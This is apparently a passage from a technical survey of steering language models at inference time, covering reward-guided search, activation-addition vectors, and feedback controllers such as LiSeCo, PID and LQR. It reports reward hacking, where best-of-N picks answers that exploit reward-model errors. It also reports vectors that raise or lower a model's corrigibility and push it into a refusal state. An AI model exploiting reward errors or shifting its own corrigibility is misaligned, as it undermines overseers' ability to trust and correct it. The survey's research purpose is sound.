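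Suppose the base model describes a meal in two words, first "not" or "very" and then "good" or "bad", with all four combinations equally likely. The reward is 1 for "very good" and "not bad" and 0 for the other two. With $\lambda = 0.25$, $q^*$ gives each rewarded phrase a probability of 49%. To match this, the second push would have to favour "good" after "very" and "bad" after "not", but the same vector applies in both cases. The best available vectors therefore favour one phrase. With one of them, for example, the model earns a high reward by writing "very good" 96% of the time, but it writes "not bad" less than 0.1% of the time.

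AISP's averaging can cancel out useful pushes. If noise of $+1$ and noise of $-1$ produce equally good responses, their average is 0, which is no push. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler becomes less efficient when the ideal noise distribution is far from a single bell curve.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

All these methods select for whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most. If 1% of responses are poor but get a very high score by mistake, the highest-scoring of 512 responses is one of them more than 99% of the time.

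Small searches can still help, because they usually improve the answer before they find such a mistake. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as $N$ grows or reverses direction exactly once. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) measured the decline on school mathematics problems with known answers. When they used best-of-$N$ with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

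In a similar case from Wang and colleagues' translation tests, choosing the best of 60 German translations lowered an independent quality score from 89.0 to 82.7 and raised the share of sentences that couldn't be matched between source and translation from 4.4% to 10.8%.

These results weaken the evidence for MISVO on SHP, where Entesari and colleagues used the same reward model to guide the search and to judge the result. That model, which has 600 million parameters and comes from the Skywork series, is one of those for which Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics rose and then fell. The same may not happen on Reddit questions, but finding out would require an independent judge. MISVO's diversity and coherence scores stayed close to those of best-of-$N$, which rules out obvious repetition but not fluent answers that exploit the reward model. GPT-4's preference for AISP is better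 evidence of a real improvement, though of a smaller one than the rewards suggest.

Steering could make the problem worse than best-of-$N$ does, because it can reach responses that the base model would almost never write, and the reward model is least reliable on those. A KL penalty limits this but penalises all unusual text alike. Yu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then subtract its prediction error from the reward. A large error suggests that the response is unfamiliar to the reward model. With this correction, accuracy on the school problems was still 81.1% at $N = 512$.

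Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing among the $N$ responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is a response's score and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the score less influence. Their procedure for tuning $\lambda$ needs some examples whose true quality is known.

### The cost of searching

Entesari and colleagues gave every method the same number of responses, but not the same amount of time or memory:

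| Method (256 responses) | LFM2.5 1.2B | Memory | Gemma 3 4B | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-$N$ | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
| MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

In the time MISVO takes, best-of-$N$ could draw about 500 responses instead of 256, and the paper doesn't test whether that would close the gap. Best-of-$N$ can also generate all its responses at once, while the other methods must finish each round before starting the next.

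The vectors are specific to one prompt, so each new prompt requires a new search. *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) instead computes a single vector in advance from the hidden states of a model's answers to 1,500 mathematics problems and reuses it for every new question.

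## Adding a fixed vector to activations

Using one vector for many prompts avoids a new search for each answer. The usual way to make the vector needs only some example texts and a few minutes of computation. Steering with it is open-loop, because the change to the activations stays the same whatever the model has written.

### The basic recipe

Suppose we want a model to write positive reviews. We run it on some positive and some negative reviews and record the hidden state $h(x)$ at the same layer of each, usually at the last token. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

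$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

This is a difference-in-means vector. During generation, the program replaces $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Say the positive reviews have states of (4, 3) and (2, 1), and the negative ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference $v$ is (2, 1). If the model reaches the state (0, 1) while writing a new review, a strength of 1 moves it to (2, 2) and a strength of 2 moves it to (4, 3). A negative strength pushes toward negative reviews.

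The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. But if all the positive reviews were about restaurants and all the negative ones about films, the vector would also push the output toward restaurants.

### Six sources of vectors

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes Activation Addition, which makes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. The method subtracts the activations for a prompt such as "Hate" from those for "Love", scales the difference and adds it to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. The vector is computed without optimisation, although the researchers had to tune the layer and strength. At the best layer, a vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL use wedding-related words in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

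A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector because the prompts differ in more than the target behaviour. Contrastive Activation Addition reduces this noise by averaging the activation differences over hundreds of pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made each pair from one multiple-choice question. One prompt ended with the answer letter for the desired behaviour, and the other ended with the other letter. They read the activations at the answer letter. The effect of the letters themselves cancels out in the average if the desired answer is "A" about half the time.

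In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes from developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy failed to raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which fell slightly from 0.63 to 0.60.

Inference-Time Intervention acts on individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each run their own comparison of tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to separate true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. The method then shifts only the heads with the most accurate probes:

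$$x_h \leftarrow x_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the truthful direction for head $h$, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 standard deviations for their main comparison.

"Inference-Time Intervention" also compared directions for the added vector. Using a probe's weights amounts to one gradient step toward a higher probe score, much like a step of PPLM. This raised the test score on common misconceptions from 30.5% to 34.8%, while using a difference in means raised it to 42.3%. The difference in means therefore gave the better direction, though the trained probes were useful for choosing heads. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the test score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The test score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a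 model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

A difference in means moves every activation by the same amount, so it can't correct a difference in spread. Suppose a neuron's values are $-2$, 0 and 2 on toxic text and 4, 5 and 6 on harmless text. Adding the difference of 5 gives 3, 5 and 7, which is too spread out. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, sort both sets of values and fit a straight line from one to the other by least squares:

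$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta, \qquad a \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, T(a)$$

In the example, $\omega = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$ give exactly 4, 5 and 6. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the spread of the target values instead of the source values, which would make $\omega$ equal to 2.) Activation transport treats every neuron separately and fits the layers in order, so each fit accounts for the changes made to earlier layers. When $\omega$ is not 1, the amount added depends on the activation, so it is not strictly a fixed vector.

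On Gemma 2 2B, transport reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%. A version that only shifted the means reached 0.54%, so matching the spread as well did not reduce them further. Matching the spread did make the strength easier to set. Transport was best at adding a chosen concept to the text at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, while the mean shift needed about 2.5.

Sparse autoencoders supply vectors without any examples of the target behaviour. An autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

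$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature that we can use as a steering vector, but we have to find the right one. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for features that were among the most active when a prompt included an instruction but not when the instruction was missing. With one such feature and no instruction, Gemma 2 9B wrote entirely in capitals 81.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a difference in means. For output in the JSON data format, the best feature worked 43.9% of the time and the difference in means 97.6%. The features' automatic labels were a poor guide to their effects. The label of the successful capitals feature mentions rules in user agreements, and one feature with a JSON label never produced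 valid JSON.

The last option is to train the vector itself by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, so that desired outputs $y$ become more likely:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x;\; h + \alpha v)$$

Turner and colleagues describe an early example by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in which each vector made a frozen model reproduce one particular sentence almost perfectly. Later methods train one shared vector on many examples so that it works on new prompts (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*).

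| Method | What it optimises | Where it usually acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Addition | Nothing | Start of the prompt, one layer |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Nothing | All tokens after the prompt, one layer |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Probes that select heads | Selected heads, each new token |
| Activation transport | Fit between two sets of activations | Individual neurons in many layers |
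| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Reconstruction from few features | One layer |
| Trained vector | Probability of desired outputs | One or more layers |

### Why a straight push can change behaviour

It isn't obvious that adding the same vector to very different sentences should have a consistent effect. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a hidden state is roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept:

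$$h \approx \sum_i \beta_i d_i$$

The number $\beta_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present. If the directions are nearly at right angles, adding $m\,d_i$ raises $\beta_i$ by $m$ and hardly changes the strengths of the other concepts. Subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's leaves only the concepts whose average strength differs between the two groups. In an early example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

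The hypothesis alone doesn't predict how much the output will change. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, add an account of this, which they first put forward in 2025. They use "belief" for the probability that the model assigns to a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. If a linear probe can read that probability from the hidden state, a push of size $m$ adds a constant to its log-odds. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt add to the log-odds too:

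$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence.

Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds of a behaviour raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.28, or from 0.50 to 0.88. It can also replace examples. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the behaviour reaches a probability of 0.50 after 16 examples without steering and after 4 with it.

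Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 examples per prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula fits closely for so few constants, but it describes averages over many questions and failed at large steering strengths. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

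If the account were exact, adding a fixed vector could come close to the KL-regularised target $q^*$. Suppose the reward is 1 for text that fits the concept and 0 for other text. Then $q^*$ multiplies the odds of the concept by $e^{1/\lambda}$, and the vector multiplies them by $e^{am}$. The two are the same when $am = 1/\lambda$, provided the vector changes nothing else about the text. Strong steering damages the text, so this can hold only over a limited range.

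### Basins and thresholds

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers tend to absorb small pushes, although the linear picture suggests that a small push should have a small effect. They rotated an activation in a chosen direction without changing its length, ran each rotated version through several layers and measured how quickly the output moved.

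The output changed slowly around activations from real text, which means the layers were mapping neighbouring activations closer together. Finlayson and colleagues call these regions basins. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, where a small rotation changed the output much more. Artificial activations with matching statistics mostly lacked such barriers.

This would explain why steering often does little until its strength reaches a threshold. Suppose two basins lie on a line, with centres at 0 and 10 and a border at 5. If steering moves an activation from 0 to 3, the layers pull it back toward 0, but if steering moves it to 6, they carry it on toward 10.

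In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. They asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed the state of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the states of the following tokens stayed in that basin without further steering.

They also steered the model from English to Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that would land it at the centre of the neighbouring basin. These are the results for 10,000 tokens of general web text, where the remaining outputs were neutral tokens such as punctuation:

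| Steering strength | Chinese | Not Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain difference in means | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen per token to reach the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible per token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The basin method produced 19% less non-Chinese output than tuned steering, according to the paper's summary, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. Tuning a single strength achieved most of the available improvement, but the basin method did better without being fitted to Chinese output. Its advantage was also larger on web text than on the Wikipedia text used for tuning. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the basins affect what the model writes.

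The basin and belief accounts may describe the same behaviour at different scales. If the model's behaviour switches suddenly at a different steering strength for each prompt, the average over many prompts is a smooth curve like the one Bigelow and colleagues fitted. To test this, researchers would need to steer the model on individual prompts at many closely spaced strengths.

### Reading activations before the behaviour appears

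Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that a vector for emoji-heavy writing works badly when it is built from text full of emoji. They compared ways of collecting activations on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for tasks such as mentioning dogs, sounding angry or refusing. A response counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

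| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best steering vectors come from activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the request but not yet produced any of the behaviour. Activations after the answer reflect what the model has already written, so they are less useful for making it write the same kind of thing again. Averages over prompts and answers work fairly well, perhaps because activations partway through an answer also have to help produce the next words in the same style. When Ye and colleagues removed the direction found at the last prompt token from such an average, steering success on Gemma 2 9B fell from 52% to 31%.

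Contrastive Activation Addition takes its activations at the answer letter, after the choice has appeared, so taking them at an earlier position might improve the method, but Ye and colleagues used free-text answers and did not test this directly.

They then built prompts that stop just before the behaviour. For dogs, the prompt contains an instruction and several answers that mention dogs, then ends with the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The state at "my" carries information that leads to "dog", but also information about stress and unfinished sentences. To remove this other information, the researchers ran the last question and unfinished answer without the rest of the prompt and subtracted the resulting state, a step they call tail subtraction. On Gemma 2 9B, average success was 29% with no subtraction, 60% with ordinary contrasting examples and 86%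 with tail subtraction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 17%, 35% and 55%.

All these figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so a user who must fix the settings in advance would probably get weaker results. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, reading the state before the answer still beat averaging over answers alone.

### Vectors generated from text descriptions

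Steering a model towards a new behaviour normally requires new examples or training. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a hypernetwork to generate steering vectors from descriptions such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". A hypernetwork is a network whose output sets part of another network's computation. Theirs starts as a copy of the base model with some later layers removed. It processes the description, and a small extra network turns its final hidden state into the steering vector.

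During training, the program adds this vector to the base model's activations and compares the output with an example of the desired text. The gradient passes back through the frozen base model to the hypernetwork. Training used about 16,000 descriptions.

A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for following the user's request, following the description and fluency. The figures below use the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any score is zero. "Seen" descriptions appeared in training, though with different user prompts.

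| Vector | Gemma 2 2B, seen | Gemma 2 2B, unseen | Gemma 2 9B, seen | Gemma 2 9B, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Trained separately for each description | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

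On the larger model, HyperSteer's vectors for unseen descriptions were as good as vectors trained specifically for each description. But performance grew only logarithmically with the number of training descriptions, so each further gain requires much more data.

The version that takes only the description as input produces a fixed vector. The best version also takes in the base model's activations on the user's prompt and produces a different vector for each prompt. Its large lead on both models suggests that using the same vector for every prompt is a serious limitation.

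### Choosing the layer, position and strength

Most researchers choose the layer at which to add the vector by trying many. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13B version. In the 7B model, activations for refusing and complying overlapped at layer 9 and separated at layer 10. A vector taken from an earlier layer would therefore contain little information about refusal, while adding a vector near the end leaves few layers to process it. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked even at the first layer and had its strongest effect at layer 6. A topic may need less processing than refusal because it is present in the individual words.

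The position where the vector is added affects how much of the text it influences. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a sweep over the layers of three Llama 2 models that also steers the prompt. Adding the vector at one position can be enough, as in the refused question about the sky, because it changes the key-value cache entries that later tokens attend to and the words that the model continues from. Finlayson and colleagues had to add a larger vector at that one position than is usual when steering every token.

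Strength is the hardest of the three to set. Its units differ between methods, so a multiplier of 1 in one paper can't be compared with a multiplier of 15 in another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose with strength at first, then fell as the model declined to comment more often.

The strength can also follow a schedule. Xie reduces it with each token $t$, counting from zero:

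$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth. On school mathematics problems, steering at a constant high strength made Gemma 2 2B write "Since" over and over. With decaying strength, its accuracy rose from 5.8% to 16.8%. Starting the answer with "Since" gave 16.4% without the vector, so the vector seems to have helped mainly by making the model begin with a good first word.

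A schedule fixed in advance cannot adjust for differences between prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a fixed vector is the same however much of the behaviour is already present. In the two-number example, we can measure positivity as $h \cdot v / \|v\|^2$, which averages 1.6 for the positive reviews and 0.6 for the negative ones. Steering with a strength of 1 always adds 1 to this measure. It raises a state of (1, 1) from 0.6 to the positive average, but it raises (0, 1) only to 1.2 and pushes (3, 2), already at the average, to 2.6. That is higher than either positive example, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

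Wehner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that difference-in-means vectors are the best choice for moving negative examples onto positive ones, but can considerably harm examples that are already positive. A single tuned steering strength is therefore a compromise between prompts that need a large shift and prompts that need none. To do better, the controller has to measure the activation before setting how far to move it, which makes the steering closed-loop.

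## Feedback control from layer to layer

A controller that measures an activation before changing it can adjust the size of the change to suit the measurement. In the two-number example, adding 1.4 times the vector to the state (0, 1) and 1.0 times the vector to (1, 1) brings both to a positivity of 1.6, the average for positive reviews. The state (3, 2) is already at 1.6, so the controller adds nothing.

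The next layer transforms the corrected activation, which may drift away from the target again, so it makes sense to treat each layer as a time step and measure again. RE-Control corrects activations at the last layer, once per token, while a controller that works through the layers can make dozens of corrections per token. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that feedback suits language models for the same reason it suits jet engines. Engineers keep an engine within safe limits by measuring and correcting a few important quantities, without a complete account of how the engine behaves.

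### Keeping a probe's score within bounds

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a probe at each layer to predict an attribute of the text from the newest token's activation $x$. For toxicity, an existing classifier scored about 30,000 internet comments, and each probe learned to reproduce the scores:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The user chooses a permitted range for the probability, from $\alpha_{\min}$ to $\alpha_{\max}$. During generation, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) looks for the smallest change $\theta$ that puts the activation in that range:

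$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_{\min} \le \sigma\big(w^\top(x + \theta)\big) \le \alpha_{\max}$$

Any movement at right angles to $w$ leaves the probe's output unchanged, so the smallest change must lie along $w$. If the only requirement is that the probability stays at or below $p$, and the activation exceeds that limit, the solution is

$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

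If the activation already meets the limit, $\theta$ is zero.

Suppose the score $w^\top x$ is 2, which corresponds to a toxicity probability of 0.88, and the squared length of $w$ is 4. A probability limit of 0.1 corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$. The score has to fall by 4.20, and dividing by 4 gives a change to $x$ of about $-1.05w$. An activation with a score of $-2$, just over the limit, changes by about $-0.05w$, and one with a score of $-3$ is left unchanged.

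Ideally, the controller would choose the changes at all layers together, minimising their total squared size while accounting for each change's effect on later layers. Because the layers are highly nonlinear, no formula gives the solution, and searching for it numerically would require gradients through the model at every token. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore ignore the effects on later layers and solve a separate problem at each layer.

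This can make the total change larger than necessary. Suppose the score is 1.5 at one layer, the next layer doubles whatever it receives, and the limit is 1 at both. If $w$ has length 1, the separate solutions lower the score by 0.5, let it double from 1 to 2, then lower it by 1, so the sum of squared changes is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. A controller that accounted for the doubling would lower the score by 0.8 and then by 0.4, reducing the sum to 0.80. Both approaches keep the score within the limits, but larger changes are more likely to damage the text.

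### What the guarantee covers

LiSeCo's formula guarantees the probe's score. In tests on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, Cheng and Amo Alonso steered every layer after the eighth toward narrow ranges between 0 and 1, and the probe scores fell within the chosen range each time.

The guarantee would extend to the generated text only if the probe gave the correct attribute score at every activation the model can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge is rarely the case. Their probes reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. A probe also scores the text so far, which may be a poor predictor of how the text will end. And even if a probe can detect a property in an activation, the model may not use that property when it chooses words.

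In the experiments, lower probe targets consistently produced fewer toxic or negative texts, but some texts were still toxic with a target near 0, and some were not toxic with a target near 1. Only steering between English and Spanish covered the full range. LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as activation transport and kept perplexity close to that of unsteered text.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested language steering on unfamiliar text. They had trained the probes on 2,010 English sentences and their Spanish translations, taken from online news, travel guides and textbooks. The table gives the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the output was Spanish:

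| English prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training text | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. The probes were trained only on English and Spanish, so they may have learned to detect text that is not English, which includes text in any Romance language. The probe score could then match the user's target even though the output was in the wrong language.

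LiSeCo was less effective once the text already had the unwanted attribute. Gemma took several tokens to switch out of English, whereas the other two models tended to switch immediately after the prompt. The switch can take time, possibly because LiSeCo changes only the newest token's activations and the rest of the context remains English.

### Changing the direction as well as the distance

A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so LiSeCo can adjust how far it moves an activation but always moves it along the same line. Suppose harmless text has activations near 0 on some scale, and harmful text near $-3$ and $+3$. The difference in means between the two groups is zero, and no single direction would correct both kinds of harmful text.

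Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, handle such cases with a barrier function $h(a)$, which is positive where activations are desirable and negative elsewhere. They use the logarithm of how much more common an activation is in desirable text than in undesirable text:

$$h(a) = \log \frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}$$

If both groups follow bell curves of the same unit spread in every direction, the gradient of $h$ is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the ordinary difference in means. ODESteer makes no such assumption. It fits $h$ by logistic regression on products of the activation's coordinates, so the gradient can point in different directions at different activations. It then follows the gradient for a set time $T$:

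$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\nabla h(a)}{\|\nabla h(a)\|}$$

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), hence the name. A single step of length $T$ gives $a + T\,v(a)$, where $v(a)$ is the normalised gradient, so adding a steering vector amounts to solving the equation in one step. In the example above, one step of length 4 from $+3$ overshoots 0 and lands at $-1$, while many small steps approach 0 and stay close to it.

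The "time" $t$ tracks steps within one layer, not depth, and $T$ sets the steering strength. In theory, an activation that enters the desirable region stays there as $t$ increases, but the next layer can move it out again. Because the procedure runs for the same $T$ wherever it starts and the gradient always has length 1, an activation that was already desirable travels as far as one that wasn't.

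On Llama 3.1 8B, ODESteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.226 to 0.116, while perplexity rose from 19.1 to 21.0. A test of its components on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, suggests which part matters. The score is again truthfulness times informativeness:

| Model | Unsteered | Linear probe direction | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, many steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
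| Falcon 7B | 29.0% | 34.7% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 46.4% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 54.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

A single step gave more than 80% of the improvement over the linear probe, so the curved boundary matters much more than solving the equation accurately. Zhao and colleagues call the method feedback control because the direction depends on the current activation, which is true even of the one-step version.

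*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned barriers to enforce several safety constraints at once. Its recommended version computes the correction using all the active constraints, since fixing only the two worst violations can neglect the others.

### Errors that persist through the layers

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) apply the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used designs in engineering. The error $r(k)$ at layer $k$ is the difference in mean activations between text with the desired behaviour and text without it. Adding a multiple of this error to the activations is proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error. They show that Activation Addition and the mean-shifting version of activation transport are both forms of proportional control.

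Proportional control usually leaves some error behind. Suppose each layer passes on the remaining error and adds a constant disturbance of 1:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - u_k + 1$$

With a push of half the error, an initial error of 4 falls to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and settles at 2, where the push is 1, just enough to cancel the disturbance. A stronger push would leave a smaller error but make the activations more likely to oscillate.

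PID Steering adds two terms:

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\,\big(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

The integral term, with gain $K_i$, adds up past errors, so it keeps growing as long as an error remains. With $K_i = 0.25$ in the example, the error goes from 4 to 3, 1.5 and 0. It then overshoots to about $-1.7$, because the accumulated sum still adds to the push, and eventually returns to 0. The derivative term, with gain $K_d$, weakens the push while the error is falling, which is meant to limit the overshoot.

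Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term removes the part of a steady disturbance that a push at the previous layer could have produced, provided the gains are small enough to keep the system stable. Any other disturbance remains. The results apply once the error has had enough layers to settle. One of their demonstrations uses an untrained network with 150 layers, far more than the 26 of Gemma 2 2B or the 32 of Llama 3 8B.

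*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* raises the more basic objection that PID Steering is open-loop during generation. The error $r(k)$ is an average over training examples, computed before anyone uses the steered model, so the formula produces one fixed vector per layer for every prompt. Feedback takes place only while the program constructs these vectors, when it steers the training examples at one layer and measures the remaining difference at the next.

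Even the feedback during construction is optional. A simpler version computes every $r(k)$ from unsteered activations, so the computed error doesn't reflect the effect of steering. The integral term then just adds vectors from earlier layers to the current one, and it keeps adding them even if steering has already removed the error.

In the original experiments, PID Steering reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. Without the integral and derivative terms, the rates were 0.68% and 1.21%. The improvements from adding these terms are about as large as the variation between runs, though each figure is an average of ten runs. Most of the benefit came from raising $K_i$ from 0 to 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the three gains one at a time, which they acknowledge may miss better combinations.

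### Planning through the remaining layers

LiSeCo measures activations during generation but doesn't account for what later layers will do. PID Steering carries errors forward from layer to layer but doesn't measure the current activation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, by Skifstad, Yang and Chou, presents Activation-LQR, which measures the current activation and also accounts for what later layers will do. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a method from 1960 for controlling systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the input.

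Suppose the state $z$ is the distance from the target, and one layer turns it into $2z + u$, where $u$ is the input we choose. We want to minimise the square of the input plus the square of the resulting state. If $z = 1$, an input of 0 leaves a state of 2, so the sum is 4. An input of $-2$ cancels the error completely, but the sum is still 4. The best input is $-1$, which leaves a state of 1 and gives a sum of $1 + 1 = 2$.

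The best controller pushes harder when more layers remain, because an uncorrected error would double at each one. The best input is still a multiple of the state, $u = -Kz$. For three such layers, the best values of $K$, from last to first, are 1, 1.5 and 1.6. Starting from $z = 1$, the inputs are therefore $-1.6$, $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, and the resulting states are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The squares of these inputs and states sum to 3.2. A controller that looks only one layer ahead would use $-1$ every time, and the state would stay at 1, for a total of 6. The squared inputs alone sum to almost the same amount for both controllers (2.96 and 3), but planning ahead reduces the final error by 80%.

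Real activations have thousands of numbers, so matrices replace the multipliers. Let $A_k$ describe how layer $k$ responds to small changes in its input. The Riccati recursion starts at the last layer and works backward:

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k) + Q_k$$

$Q_k$ sets the penalty for being away from the target, $R_k$ sets the penalty for the size of the push, and $S_k$ gives the lowest total penalty still achievable from layer $k$ onward. In the scalar case with $A = 2$ and $Q = R = 1$, $S$ is 1 at the end, then 3 and 4 going backwards, which gives the three values of $K$ above.

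The full procedure has three steps before generation and one during it:

1. Run the model on text with and without the desired behaviour. At each layer, compute the difference in means, its length $\mu_k$ and its direction $v_k$.
2. Compute $A_k$, the layer's Jacobian, at the mean activation for the desired text. A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input.
3. Run the recursion once to get the gains $K_k$.
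4. For each new token, measure $v_k^\top z_k$ at every layer and add the correction

$$u_k = \big(\lambda\mu_k - v_k^\top z_k\big)\, K_k v_k$$

The bracketed term is the gap between a setpoint and the observed activation, and the user chooses $\lambda$. In the two-number example, $\lambda$ is the target positivity. A value of 1.6 matches the average positive review, and a value of 1 falls between the negative and positive averages. Since these averages differ between concepts and models, users have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

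The vector $K_k v_k$ doesn't depend on the text, so Activation-LQR adds a fixed direction at each layer, as the methods in the previous section do. But it sets the strength from a new measurement each time and chooses the direction based on its effect in later layers. The controller plans only as far as the last layer and starts again for the next token, so it doesn't account for the rest of the sentence.

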